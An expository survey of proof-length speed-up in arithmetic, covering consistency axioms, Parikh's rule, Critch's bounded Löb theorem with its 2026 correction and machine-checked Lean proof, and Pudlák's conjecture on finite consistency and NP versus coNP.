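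Willard became interested in these systems by asking how people find the motivation to think if no reasonable system can assume its own consistency. The 2018 paper extends the idea to computers, conjecturing that they will need some form of self-justifying reasoning, particularly if global warming leaves them in charge of much of civilisation for a time. The 2020 paper suggests that AI systems would be more effective if they were consistent and as aware of their own consistency as possible. Neither paper describes a program that uses such a system or compares its performance with that of one using PA.

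## Adding consistency as an axiom and the shortening of proofs

Willard's systems can prove their own consistency because they omit part of ordinary arithmetic. A reasoner that wants to keep all of a theory T can instead add Con(T) as a new axiom. T + Con(T) proves theorems that T does not, including Con(T), and it also has much shorter proofs of some theorems of T, which logicians call speed-up.

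Con(T) is the simplest of several axioms that express trust in T. According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), S^1_2 can prove that Con(T) is equivalent to reflection for sentences of the form "for all x, φ(x)", where an algorithm can check each φ(x) in polynomial time. Local reflection goes further and adds □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Uniform reflection adds, for every formula φ(x), the axiom "for all n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n)". Both imply Con(T), so a reasoner that adopts either one instead of Con(T) still has short proofs of everything Con(T) makes short to prove.

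### Gödel's claim about higher-order arithmetic

Gödel was the first to study speed-up, in a short 1936 paper. He compared PA, which has variables only for numbers, with second-order arithmetic, which adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic, which adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that at each level, some theorems have far shorter proofs one level up, and that no computable function bounds how much shorter they are. He measured proof length in lines, not symbols, and never published a proof of his claim, as Buss (2021) recounts in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*.

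If we measure length in symbols, finite consistency statements are enough to prove the claim, and Andrzej Mostowski proved this version in 1952. The claim is harder to prove if we measure length in lines. Rohit Parikh and Jan Krajíček proved that version only for languages without function symbols for addition and multiplication. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss 1994) gave the first publicly known proof that allows these symbols.

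Buss's result is also stronger than the claim that the gap exceeds every computable function. At each level, for some fixed k, there is an infinite list of theorems that all have proofs of at most k lines one level up, but no fixed number of lines is enough to prove all of them at the original level. Finite consistency statements don't seem to work here, so Buss used sentences that are each equivalent to the statement that they have no short proof. A second proof in the 1994 paper avoids self-reference.

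### Every new axiom shortens some proofs

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that speed-up doesn't depend on higher-order arithmetic or on consistency statements.

**Theorem (Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski).** Let ψ be a sentence such that no algorithm can decide which sentences T + ¬ψ proves. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of some length m in T + ψ but no proof of f(m) symbols or fewer in T.

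Pudlák gives a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some computable f does bound the lengths of proofs in T. We can assume that f never decreases.
2. For any sentence φ, T + ¬ψ proves φ exactly when T proves "ψ or φ".
3. T + ψ always has a short proof of "ψ or φ", which states the axiom ψ and then weakens it. Its length m is only slightly more than the combined length of ψ and "ψ or φ", so we can calculate a limit for it without knowing whether φ is provable.
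4. If T proves "ψ or φ" at all, it therefore has a proof of at most f(m) symbols. An algorithm can check every string up to that length.
5. This algorithm decides whether T + ¬ψ proves φ, which contradicts the assumption about ψ.

No algorithm can decide which sentences a consistent extension of Q proves. The theorem therefore applies whenever T contains Q and does not prove ψ, and in particular when T is PA and ψ is Con(PA).

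The argument gives little information about which useful theorems become easier to prove. Its sentences have the form "ψ or φ", and they are easy to prove in T + ψ only because ψ is now an axiom. Pudlák acknowledges that for strong theories, all known lower bounds on proof length concern artificial statements. For example, nobody has shown that Con(PA) shortens the proof of an ordinary theorem about prime numbers, although the argument doesn't rule this out.

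### The gap for finite consistency statements

Finite consistency statements are explicit examples of speed-up. In T + Con(T), substituting the binary numeral for n into "for all n, Con_T(n)" proves Con_T(n) in about log n symbols. Any proof in T itself needs more than n^ε symbols, by the Friedman–Pudlák lower bound.

Suppose, for illustration, that n = 2^200 and ε = 1/2. The numeral for 2^200 has 201 binary digits and appears only a few times in the proof in T + Con(T), so that proof has a few hundred symbols, apart from constants. A proof in T has more than 2^100 (about 10^30) symbols.

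With binary numerals, the gap in proof length is exponential. It can't be larger for the many theories that have polynomial-length proofs of their finite consistency, since the length of the proof in T is then at most a fixed power of n. A larger gap requires a shorter way of naming n.

### Short names for huge numbers

Let t(n) be a tower of n twos, so that t(4) = 65,536 and t(5) = 2^65,536. The binary numeral for t(6) has more than 2^65,536 digits, too many for anyone to write down. But a short formula can define "y = t(x)", so Con_T(t(n)) can stand for the sentence "there is a y such that y = t(n) and Con_T(y)". The length of this sentence is the length of the numeral for n plus a constant.

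Suppose T, like PA, proves that t(x) exists for every x. Then T + Con(T) proves Con_T(t(n)) in about log n symbols, because it proves that t(n) exists and that Con_T(y) holds for every y.

Let m be the value of t(n). Writing t(n) instead of the numeral for m barely shortens the consistency proof in T. T can prove t(n) = m by calculation, with a proof whose length is a fixed power of log m. Adding this calculation to a proof of Con_T(t(n)) gives a proof of Con_T(m), and any proof of Con_T(m) in T has more than m^ε symbols. So a proof of Con_T(t(n)) in T must have nearly m^ε symbols itself. With ε = 1/2, T needs about 2^32,768 symbols to prove Con_T(t(5)). In T + Con(T), the proof of Con_T(t(1000)) is only slightly longer than the proof of Con_T(t(5)).

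The length of the longer proof can exceed any fixed number of nested exponentials applied to the length of the shorter one. Logicians call such a gap non-elementary.

Pudlák's theorem allows t to be any increasing computable function f that T proves total, provided that T has short proofs of the values of f. If T lacks such proofs, we can replace f with a larger function g for which T has them. Let g(n) = 2^s, where s is the number of steps a program takes to compute f(n). Since 2^s has s + 1 binary digits, checking a value of g by running the program for s steps takes time polynomial in the length of that value. The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem also covers computable functions that T cannot prove total, but it doesn't give such explicit sentences.

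### Speed-up without new theorems in the old language

One theory can have much shorter proofs than another even if it proves nothing new about the objects they share. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) adds classes to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF, taken here with the axiom of choice), but the two prove the same statements about sets. GB therefore can't prove Con(ZF) if ZF is consistent, but it can prove that ZF is consistent on a definable cut.

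Robert Solovay discovered this cut. Using classes, GB can define truth for formulas about sets in a kind of inner model of ZF. The definition quantifies over classes, and GB has no induction for such formulas, so it cannot conclude that no proof in ZF ends in a contradiction. It can show only that the lengths for which it has ruled out a contradiction are closed under adding 1. This doesn't conflict with Pudlák's theorem about cuts, because GB is proving the consistency of ZF and not its own.

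GB can prove that t(n) belongs to the cut by constructing a series of shorter cuts, and Pudlák estimates the length of the resulting proof of Con_ZF(t(n)) at about n² symbols. In ZF, any proof of the same sentence has at least t(n)^ε symbols. Ignoring constants, some theorems with a GB proof of 10,000 symbols have no ZF proof shorter than a tower of 100 twos. The tower's height is proportional to the square root of the GB proof's length. Solovay showed in 1990 that the gap never grows faster than this.

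ACA₀ is related to PA in much the same way. It adds sets of numbers to PA, with an axiom that every arithmetical formula defines a set, and proves no new sentences about numbers alone. Kowalik (2025), in *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory*, cites ACA₀ over PA as a classical case of non-elementary speed-up. Kowalik also notes that in comparisons of this kind, the stronger theory usually either shortens proofs at most polynomially or has non-elementary speed-up.

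Some consequences of Ramsey's theorem for pairs give non-elementary speed-up and others do not. If we colour every pair of numbers with one of two colours, this theorem gives an infinite set whose pairs all have the same colour. Adding it to RCA₀*, a weak theory of numbers and sets, produces non-elementary speed-up. Kowalik shows that adding one of its consequences, the chain–antichain principle for infinite partial orders, does not produce such speed-up. *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size* (2026) proves that adding another, the cohesive Ramsey theorem, does. As with GB, the speed-up occurs because RCA₀* with this theorem can prove on a cut that IΔ₀ + Exp is consistent. An axiom about colourings can thus shorten proofs in the same way as a consistency axiom.

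How much a truth predicate shortens proofs depends on the theory it is added to. Suppose we extend PA with a truth predicate that obeys Tarski's clauses, but don't allow the predicate in induction axioms. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) shows that this shortens PA's proofs at most polynomially. For a theory with finitely many axioms, the same extension gives a speed-up larger than any fixed number of exponentials. The extended theory can prove those axioms true one at a time, and then prove the original theory's consistency on a cut. PA's induction axioms can't be handled this way because there are infinitely many of them.

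### Short proofs that a long proof exists

Parikh showed in 1971 that PA may have a short proof of □φ even though every proof of φ is very long. Buss reports in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* that Parikh could make the gap larger than any primitive recursive function, including t. Parikh also extended the result to sentences with several boxes in front of φ.

Solovay's *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up* (2007) gives an example. Let J(n) be a tower of roughly n twos, and let Φ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "Φ has no PA proof with a code below J(1000)". The example measures proofs by their codes rather than their lengths, but the difference doesn't matter for numbers this large.

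1. PA proves □Φ by considering two cases. If Φ has a proof with a code below J(1000), then Φ is provable. If it has none, PA can establish this by checking every code below J(1000), and so prove Φ. That proof is enormous, but it has a code below J(1010).
2. The argument in step 1 is short. Solovay puts the code of its formal version below J(10).
3. Φ has no proof with a code below J(1000). If it had one, PA could verify that proof and conclude that Φ is false, so PA would be inconsistent.

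PA therefore has a relatively short proof that Φ is provable, but any proof of Φ itself has a code of at least J(1000).

Pudlák shows that the sentences Con_T(t(n)) behave the same way. T has a single proof that every Con_T(n) is provable, and substituting t(n) for n gives a proof of □Con_T(t(n)) with about log n symbols. A reasoner can easily prove that there is a proof of its own consistency up to t(5), but it could never write that proof down.

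These examples involve self-reference or consistency, but Petr Hájek, Franco Montagna and Pudlák found one that concerns only the existence of a large number. Let t(k) be a tower of k twos. In IΔ₀ + Ω₁, every proof that t(2^n) exists has length at least proportional to 2^n, but there is a proof of length polynomial in n that this statement is provable. For n = 20, the tower has about a million twos.

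### The rule "from □φ, infer φ"

Nuprl, a software system for constructing formal proofs, has a rule that lets a user infer P from a theorem stating that P is provable. Rob Arthan asked whether there was any theoretical reason to expect this rule to shorten proofs. Solovay's example, given in reply, provides one, because the rule turns the short proof of □Φ into an equally short derivation of Φ. Logicians call the rule Parikh's rule, and *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) uses "fast provability" for what a theory can prove with it.

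The rule adds no theorems if T is Σ₁-sound, meaning that T never proves a false sentence of the form "there is an x such that …", where an algorithm can check each x. The sentence □φ has this form, so if a Σ₁-sound T proves □φ, then φ has a proof, and the rule only saves the reasoner from writing it out.

Consistency alone is not enough. The consistent theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" proves □⊥, so Parikh's rule would let it derive a contradiction.

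This problem disappears if the rule requires an explicit limit on the length of the missing proof. A consistent T proves □_k φ for a particular k only if φ has a proof of at most k symbols. With this limit, the rule still applies to Solovay's example, since the argument there shows that Φ has a proof with a code below J(1010).

Parikh's rule is much weaker than the reflection axiom □φ → φ. A reasoner can use the axiom under an assumption, as in "suppose T proves φ; then φ", but it can use the rule only after proving □φ outright. The rule therefore doesn't help a reasoner show in advance that everything it will later prove is true.

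PA also can't prove that the rule adds no theorems, as Henk and Pakhomov (2016) point out in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*. If it could, it would prove in particular that □⊥ is provable only if ⊥ is, which is □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove the false statement □⊥. A reasoner that uses the rule must therefore accept it on grounds outside PA.

### Trust in the extended theory

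Adding Con(T) gives the reasoner a new theory, T + Con(T), whose consistency it now has to trust. The new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the reasoner could add Con(T + Con(T)) as another axiom, and so on. Henk and Pakhomov trace the idea of iterating consistency statements indefinitely to Alan Turing. The sequence starts with T⁰ = T, and each later theory T^(k+1) is T^k + Con(T^k). If T is Σ₁-sound, each theory is strictly stronger than the one before.

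Combining all the theories in the sequence does not end the regress. The combined theory proves Con(T^k) for each k separately, but it can't prove the single sentence "for all k, Con(T^k)". That sentence would imply the combined theory's own consistency, because any proof uses only finitely many axioms and so already belongs to some T^k. Turing extended the sequence further by numbering theories with infinite ordinals, but the results then depend heavily on the notation for the ordinals.

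The number of times a reasoner adds a consistency statement does not reliably measure how much trust it has added. A "slow" consistency statement for PA covers only the fragments IΣ_n for which a certain very fast-growing function has a value at n. The function always has a value, so these fragments together have the same theorems as PA. PA can't prove that the function always has a value, so adding the slow statement gives a theory strictly between PA and PA + Con(PA). Henk and Pakhomov study three versions of slow consistency and show that repeatedly adding the statement reaches Con(PA) in two steps for one version, but takes infinitely many for the other two.

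If we believe that T is Σ₁-sound, we can justify adding Con(T) as an axiom, because Con(T) is then true and adding it leaves the theory Σ₁-sound. The same reasoning justifies every later finite step, so this one belief supports the whole sequence T⁰, T¹, T² and so on. Believing only that T is consistent doesn't justify even the first step. For example, PA + "PA is inconsistent" becomes inconsistent if we add its own consistency as an axiom. No theory in the sequence can prove that T is Σ₁-sound, because we could then formalize the reasoning above within that theory to prove its own consistency.

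The lower bound on proof length applies again after each new consistency axiom. With ε = 1/2, a reasoner that has adopted Con(T) can prove Con_T(10^12) with a proof little longer than the forty-digit binary numeral for 10^12. To prove that T + Con(T) has no contradiction within 10^12 symbols, it still needs more than a million symbols, unless it adopts a further axiom. Whether T has short proofs of such statements about T + Con(T) is an open problem.

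## Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

A reasoner can use Löb's theorem to find proofs without adding axioms to T, because the theorem turns any proof of □A → A into a proof of A. The same theorem rules out reflection for sentences that T doesn't prove. In the preprint *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version in which each □ refers only to proofs within a length limit. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), presents it as a result about proof systems with limited computing resources, such as formal verification software. In July 2026 an AI model found a gap in the published proof, and Critch corrected one of the theorem's hypotheses. Later that year a group based mainly at ETH Zürich published a machine-checked proof for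 a particular proof system.

### Why the theorem needs a parameter

The obvious way to limit Löb's theorem, replacing □ with □_k for a fixed number k, gives the false rule "if T ⊢ □_k A → A, then T ⊢ A". By the finite check, T proves □_k A → A for every sentence A and every particular k, so the rule would let PA prove 0 = 1.

Critch rules out the finite check by replacing A with a formula p(k) and requiring one proof that covers all values of k. A single proof can't check the candidate proofs for every k, so it must show in some other way that the existence of a short proof of p(k) implies p(k).

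A program's code can supply such a reason. Suppose a program searches all proofs of up to k symbols, prints "yes" if it finds a proof that it will print "yes", and otherwise prints "no". Let p(k) be the sentence "the program with limit k prints 'yes'". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and prints "yes", so p(k) is true. T can prove this implication for all k at once from the program's code. Critch's theorem then implies that T proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k, so the program prints "yes" for those k. This answers a bounded form of Henkin's question about sentences equivalent to their own provability. A similar argument shows that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate when k is sufficiently large.

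In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people had predicted a result of this kind, but none had produced a satisfactory proof. Pudlák's work on finite consistency came close but did not apply directly, because the programs that interested Critch often refer to the lengths of proofs about them. Con_T(n) concerns the same contradiction whatever the limit n, but in □_k p(k) the sentence p(k) also mentions k, so raising the limit changes the sentence to be proved. Critch says that most of the work went into handling this.

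### The statement

Let E be the verification overhead, so that T can verify a proof of m symbols with a proof of at most E(m) symbols. The theorem's original form is roughly as follows.

**Theorem (Critch).** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable. Let f be an increasing computable function that, for every constant c, eventually exceeds every constant multiple of E(c·log k). Suppose that

T ⊢ for all k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k).

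Then there is a number k̂ such that T ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

The growth condition involves log k because each main proof in the argument is a general proof with the binary numeral for k substituted in, so its length is a constant plus a multiple of log k. T has to verify some of these proofs, and the limit f(k) must be large enough to allow this. If E is linear, f(k) = (log k)² grows fast enough. If E is a polynomial of degree 16, f(k) = (log k)^17 does. The program that prints "yes" has f(k) = k, which grows fast enough for any polynomial overhead.

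The conclusion also gives a short proof of each instance. Since one proof covers all k > k̂, substituting a numeral for k proves p(k) in a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log k. For large k this length is below f(k), so a search with length limit f(k) would find the proof.

### What each step costs

The proof requires a version of the diagonal lemma in which the self-referring formula has a free variable. For any formula G(x, k), there is a formula ψ(k) such that T proves that, for all k, ψ(k) ↔ G(the code of ψ, k). Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound also uses this version.

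It also needs four properties of the bounded box:

- **Combining proofs.** T ⊢ □_a(φ → χ) → (□_b φ → □_{a+b+s} χ), where s allows for writing χ as the last line. In this argument s is at most a multiple of log k.
- **Substituting a number.** If "for all k, φ(k)" has a proof of n symbols, then φ(k) has a proof of at most n + c·log k symbols for each k > 1, where c depends on φ. T proves this for all k at once.
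- **Verifying a proof.** If φ has a proof of n symbols, T proves □_n φ with at most E(n) symbols.
- **Verification inside T.** T ⊢ □_n φ → □_{E(n)} □_n φ, for all n at once.

The property for combining proofs is D2 with proof lengths added, and the last two properties correspond to D1 and D3. The classical proof of Löb's theorem has no separate substitution rule because it deals with a single sentence A.

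### The proof, with the lengths added up

Critch chooses a function g between log k and f(k) to limit the length of proofs of the self-referring formula ψ(k). g must eventually exceed every constant multiple of log k, but grow slowly enough that verifying a proof of g(k) symbols takes far fewer than f(k) symbols. The length of that verification, including a small allowance for calculating g(k), is h(k). If f(k) = k and E is polynomial, g(k) = (log k)² works. With an overhead of degree 16, h(k) is about (log k)^32, which k eventually exceeds.

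In the lines below, c₁, c₂ and so on are constants.

1. T ⊢ for all k, ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ for all k, □_{c₁·log k} (ψ(k) → (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k))). The left-to-right half of line 1 has a proof of fixed length, and substituting k adds a multiple of log k.
3. T ⊢ for all k, □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{g(k) + c₂·log k} (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)). This combines an assumed proof of ψ(k) with the proof from line 2.
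4. T ⊢ for all k, □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{h(k)} □_{g(k)} ψ(k), by verification inside T.
5. T ⊢ for all k, □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{g(k) + h(k) + c₃·log k} p(k), by combining the proofs from lines 3 and 4.
6. T ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{f(k)} p(k), because f(k) exceeds the sum in line 5 once k is larger than some k₁.
7. T ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k), by the theorem's assumption.
8. T ⊢ for all k > k₁, ψ(k), from lines 1 and 7.
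9. T ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_{c₄·log k} ψ(k). The proof of line 8 has a fixed length, and substituting k again adds a multiple of log k.
10. T ⊢ for all k > k₂, □_{g(k)} ψ(k), because g(k) exceeds c₄·log k once k is larger than some k₂, which we can take to be at least k₁.
11. T ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k), from lines 7 and 10. The threshold k̂ is k₂.

Lines 6 and 10 have no counterpart in the classical proof. Line 6 requires the combined length of an assumed proof of ψ(k), its verification and a few numerals to fit within f(k). Line 10 requires the actual proof of ψ(k) to fit within g(k). That proof includes the proof of the theorem's assumption, so a long proof of the assumption leads to a large threshold.

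Critch came to suspect that this kind of reasoning is not limited to formal logic and could appear in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning, but added that this claim is much harder to make precise. The theorem gives the claim only limited support, because nearly every line of the proof depends on a theory that can verify its own proofs, with a known bound on the length of the verification.

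### Short proofs of reflection

The same argument also applies to a single value of k. Suppose T proves □_k φ → φ in ℓ symbols. Let g be the largest number for which g + E(g), plus a small allowance for combining the proofs, is at most k. If ℓ is sufficiently smaller than g, the steps above still work, and T proves φ.

For example, if the overhead is exactly m² and k is 10^12, then g is just under 10^6. If T proved □_k φ → φ in far fewer than a million symbols for this k, it would also prove φ. When φ is a contradiction, □_k φ → φ is equivalent to Con_T(k), and we get the Friedman–Pudlák lower bound again.

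Bounded Löb is therefore compatible with Pudlák's polynomial-length proofs of □_k φ → φ. If T is consistent and refutes a false φ, these proofs are too long to start the Löb argument. A reasoner can have bounded reflection for all sentences if the proofs of □_k φ → φ have length at least roughly the inverse of the overhead, but a shorter proof exists only when T also proves φ.

### Is the threshold an ordinary number?

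Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised an early objection to the preprint. PA cannot distinguish the ordinary numbers from structures that also contain infinite elements. Stevens argued that the threshold k̂ might be one of these infinite elements, which would make the theorem useless to a program with a finite limit.

The objection would succeed against a weaker theorem that said only that T proves "there is a k̂ such that p(k) holds for all k > k̂". For example, let T be the consistent theory PA + "PA is inconsistent", and let p(k) be "some number below k codes a proof of a contradiction in PA". T proves that p(k) holds for all k beyond some threshold, but it also refutes p(k) for each standard natural number k, by calculation.

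Critch's theorem sets the threshold outside the theory. For some ordinary number k̂, T proves "for all k > k̂, p(k)", with the numeral for k̂ written in the sentence. A program that searches for proofs checks finite strings, so it doesn't have to work inside any particular structure. Once k is large enough, one of the strings within the program's length limit is a proof of p(k).

### The gap found in 2026

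OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap in Critch's published proof while helping Levine prepare open problems for mathematicians. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of candidate problems in one night, and Levine asked Sol to check whether they were open and well posed. Sol found the gap while checking a problem about how much longer proofs become when we apply Löb's theorem. It proposed a repair, which appears as MAIS-P2 in Levine's Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository. Critch announced a corrected hypothesis on X on 28 July.

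Levine does not describe the gap in detail, but refers to "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem". This most likely concerns lines 6 and 10. The original hypothesis is that f in fact grows faster than the overhead. But line 6 is a theorem of T, so T itself must prove that f(k) exceeds the sum in line 5 for all k > k₁. Line 10 requires the same for g.

An example shows that the original hypothesis is not enough. Suppose T is consistent and its overhead is polynomial. Define f by a program that, on input k, returns 0 if some number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction in T, and returns k otherwise. Since T is consistent, the program always returns k, so f satisfies the growth condition. Let p(k) be "no number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction in T".

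T proves □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k by considering two cases:

- If no number up to k codes a contradiction, p(k) is true, and so is the implication.
- If some number up to k does, f(k) is 0. No proof has zero symbols, so □_{f(k)} p(k) is false, and the implication is again true.

The original theorem would then imply that T proves p(k) for all k > k̂. That amounts to a proof of Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out. The argument fails at line 6, because T can't prove that f(k) > 0 for all large k.

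The theorem therefore depends on how we define f in the language of T as well as on its values. If we define the same function as f(k) = k, the example no longer works. The repaired theorem requires T to prove that the growth comparisons hold above a specific standard natural number, because a proof only that some threshold exists would bring back the problem Stevens described.

This correction has little effect on the intended applications. Programs such as FairBot_k use f(k) = k, and g(k) = (log k)² is easy to define. If the overhead has an explicit polynomial bound, PA can prove the comparisons using ordinary facts about polynomials and logarithms. Establishing the polynomial bound and showing that the theory can prove it are much harder.

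### A machine-checked proof

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) does this for a particular proof system, S. It uses Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel checks every step of a proof. S consists of PA and an axiom about two extra constants, which stand for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". The constants don't affect the Löb argument.

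Their version of the theorem has f(k) = k. If S proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k above some k₁, then there is a k₂ such that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k > k₂.

Critch's theorem had rested on assumptions about the efficiency of the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues list four of them, as a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell states them, and explain what became of each in S:

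| Assumption | In the system S |
|---|---|
| The system can represent every computable function | true, because S contains PA |
| Writing the number k takes at most a multiple of log k symbols | true, because S uses binary numerals |
| Proofs can introduce abbreviations | not needed |
| Verifying a proof of m symbols takes at most a multiple of m symbols | replaced by a proved bound of degree 16 |

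The last assumption was the hardest to deal with. Duclaux and colleagues first proved bounded Löb on the condition that S can verify its own proofs with polynomial overhead and can prove that it can. This stage took about 23,000 lines of Lean, including the definitions of S and proof length. Proving the condition took another 96,000 lines, about 60 per cent of the whole project. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, but Lean's kernel checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them.

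A polynomial of degree 16 is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of log k, not proofs of k symbols. Raising that length to the 16th power gives a larger power of log k, which still grows much more slowly than k.

Degree 16 is an upper bound and may be far above the true overhead. In the calculus S uses, each step of a proof is a set of formulas, and the proof's length counts every formula in the set again at every step. Pudlák's 1987 lower bound corresponds to an overhead of about m(log m)² in a different calculus. Nobody has shown that the overhead for S must be close to the 16th power.

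### How large the threshold could be

The Lean proof shows that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it. A high degree can make the threshold very large. In a simplified example, suppose the overhead were exactly m^16 and the proofs to be verified had exactly log₂ k symbols. Verification would then fit within k symbols only if (log₂ k)^16 were below k. Apart from k = 1 and k = 2, this requires k to be above about 2^108, or 3 × 10^32. At k = 2^100, verification would take 100^16 = 10^32 symbols, but the limit would be about 10^30.

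The assumption that proofs have log₂ k symbols is also optimistic, because real proofs contain much more than one numeral. The table compares this assumption with proofs of 1,000·log₂ k symbols. For each length, it gives the approximate value k must exceed before the verification fits, ignoring the other terms in line 5.

| Verification overhead | Proofs of log₂ k symbols | Proofs of 1,000·log₂ k symbols |
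|---|---|---|
| m | no minimum | 14,000 |
| m² | 16 | 9 × 10^8 |
| m⁴ | 65,536 | 2 × 10^19 |
| m^16 | 3 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^87 |

If the proofs had (log₂ k)² symbols instead, an overhead of m^16 would put the threshold at 2^256, or about 10^77.

A proof of p(k) may still be short at these values of k. At k = 2^108, the 1,000·log₂ k symbols in the last column come to only 108,000. But a program with limit k may have to search through every shorter string before it finds the proof, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Below the threshold, the Löb argument stops working, but p(k) might have a short proof of some other kind.

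These figures do not estimate the threshold for S, because they leave out the constants. Duclaux and colleagues also use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that S can prove the assumption for their programs. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't give its length, which the threshold depends on. Calculating a numerical threshold would require an explicit proof of the assumption and explicit constants for the overhead.

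### The open problem MAIS-01

In problem MAIS-01, Levine makes the question of proof length precise. Fix a proof system and a way of coding its proofs. Suppose the system proves □P → P in at most k symbols, where □P means that P has a proof, with no limit on its length. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P. The problem is to find the smallest function F(k, |P|), where |P| is the length of P, such that P always has a proof of at most F(k, |P|) symbols.

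The ten-line proof of Löb's theorem gives a rough upper bound. Line 8 proves the self-referring sentence B in about k symbols plus an amount that depends on |P|. Line 9 proves □B by verifying that proof, which takes about E(k) symbols if P is short. The remaining lines add little, so F is polynomial in k and |P| if the overhead is polynomial. With an overhead of m^16, however, a 1,000-symbol proof of □P → P would guarantee only that P has a proof of about 10^48 symbols, ignoring constants. An overhead of m(log m)² would reduce this to about 100,000 symbols.

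Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system, which would turn the theorem "from a possibility theorem into a budget". A related task is to prove the growth comparisons inside a specific system and then calculate a threshold for k above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. Another question is whether the threshold for a family of such programs grows polynomially with the length of their code.

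As a first step, Levine suggests running a bounded proof search in a weak system for two explicit programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Checking every string would be feasible only for very short proofs, so the experiment needs either a system with unusually compact proofs or a search that rules out most candidates without checking them individually.

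## Finite consistency of stronger theories, optimal proof systems and NP versus coNP

Pudlák's short proofs of Con_T(n) and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem both concern what a theory proves about its own proofs. A reasoner that uses T might also want to know whether a stronger theory, such as T + Con(T), has a short contradiction. If T + Con(T) is consistent, T can prove Con_{T+Con(T)}(n) for each n by the finite check, but the proof is exponentially long. In 1986 Pudlák asked whether T also has proofs of polynomial length, and he conjectures that it does not. Nobody has proved this, and a general proof would also show that NP ≠ coNP, a major open problem.

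### Where the truth-definition method stops

A contradiction in T + Con(T) amounts to a proof in T of ¬Con(T), which is the sentence □⊥. So T has to prove that □⊥ has no proof of at most n symbols.

Partial truth definitions give T a polynomial-length proof of each instance of bounded reflection, including □_n □⊥ → □⊥. T therefore has a short proof that if □⊥ had a proof of at most n symbols, T would be inconsistent. To finish the argument, T would still have to refute □⊥, which means proving Con(T). Short proofs of Con_T(m) are not enough, because they rule out only proofs of ⊥ with at most m symbols, and □⊥ puts no limit on the proof's length.

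Krajíček's *Proof complexity and arithmetic* gives a more extreme case, in which a weak theory of bounded arithmetic has to prove the finite consistency of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. There seems to be no better method than listing all candidate proofs and checking each one.

In the rest of this section, "theory" means a consistent theory that contains S^1_2 and whose set of axioms is decidable in polynomial time. Pudlák states the general conjecture as follows.

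**Conjecture (Pudlák).** For every theory S there is a theory T such that no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest S-proofs of Con_T(n).

A stronger version says which theories T have this property: all those that prove Con(S). The simplest example is S + Con(S).

The conjecture could hold even if the proofs are much shorter than an exhaustive check. For example, a length of n^(log n) eventually exceeds every polynomial, but with base-2 logarithms it is about 10^30 for n = 1,000, while an exhaustive check would cover about 10^1301 strings.

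### From one consistency axiom to many

Pudlák supports the choice of S + Con(S) with a lemma about chains of theories. Suppose R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n), and S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). Then R also has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), by the following argument inside R:

1. Suppose some proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction.
2. S can verify this proof, so S proves ¬Con_T(n) in polynomially many symbols.
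3. S also has a polynomial-length proof of Con_T(n), which R can check.
4. Together these give a contradiction in S of at most r(n) symbols, for some polynomial r.
5. R has a polynomial-length proof of Con_S(r(n)), so this is impossible.

Suppose that every theory T had polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of T + Con(T). By the lemma, T would also have such proofs for T + Con(T) with its own consistency added, and for every later theory in the sequence T¹, T², T³ and so on. Pudlák finds it implausible that T would have short proofs for theories so much stronger than T + Con(T), but it isn't a contradiction.

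The proofs would also soon become too long to use, because the exponents multiply. If each step took n^3 symbols and verification took no more than that, T would need about n^9 symbols for T² and n^27 for T³. For n = 1,000, these are 10^27 and 10^81.

### Propositional proof systems

The conjecture has an equivalent form about propositional formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A tautology is a formula that is true whatever values its variables have, such as "p or not p". Checking this with a truth table takes 2^v rows for v variables, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

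A set is in NP if its members have short certificates, and in coNP if the strings outside it do. The set of tautologies is in coNP, because an assignment that makes a formula false certifies that the formula is not a tautology. It is also coNP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any coNP problem into the question of whether some formula is a tautology. If NP = coNP, then every tautology also has a short certificate of some kind.

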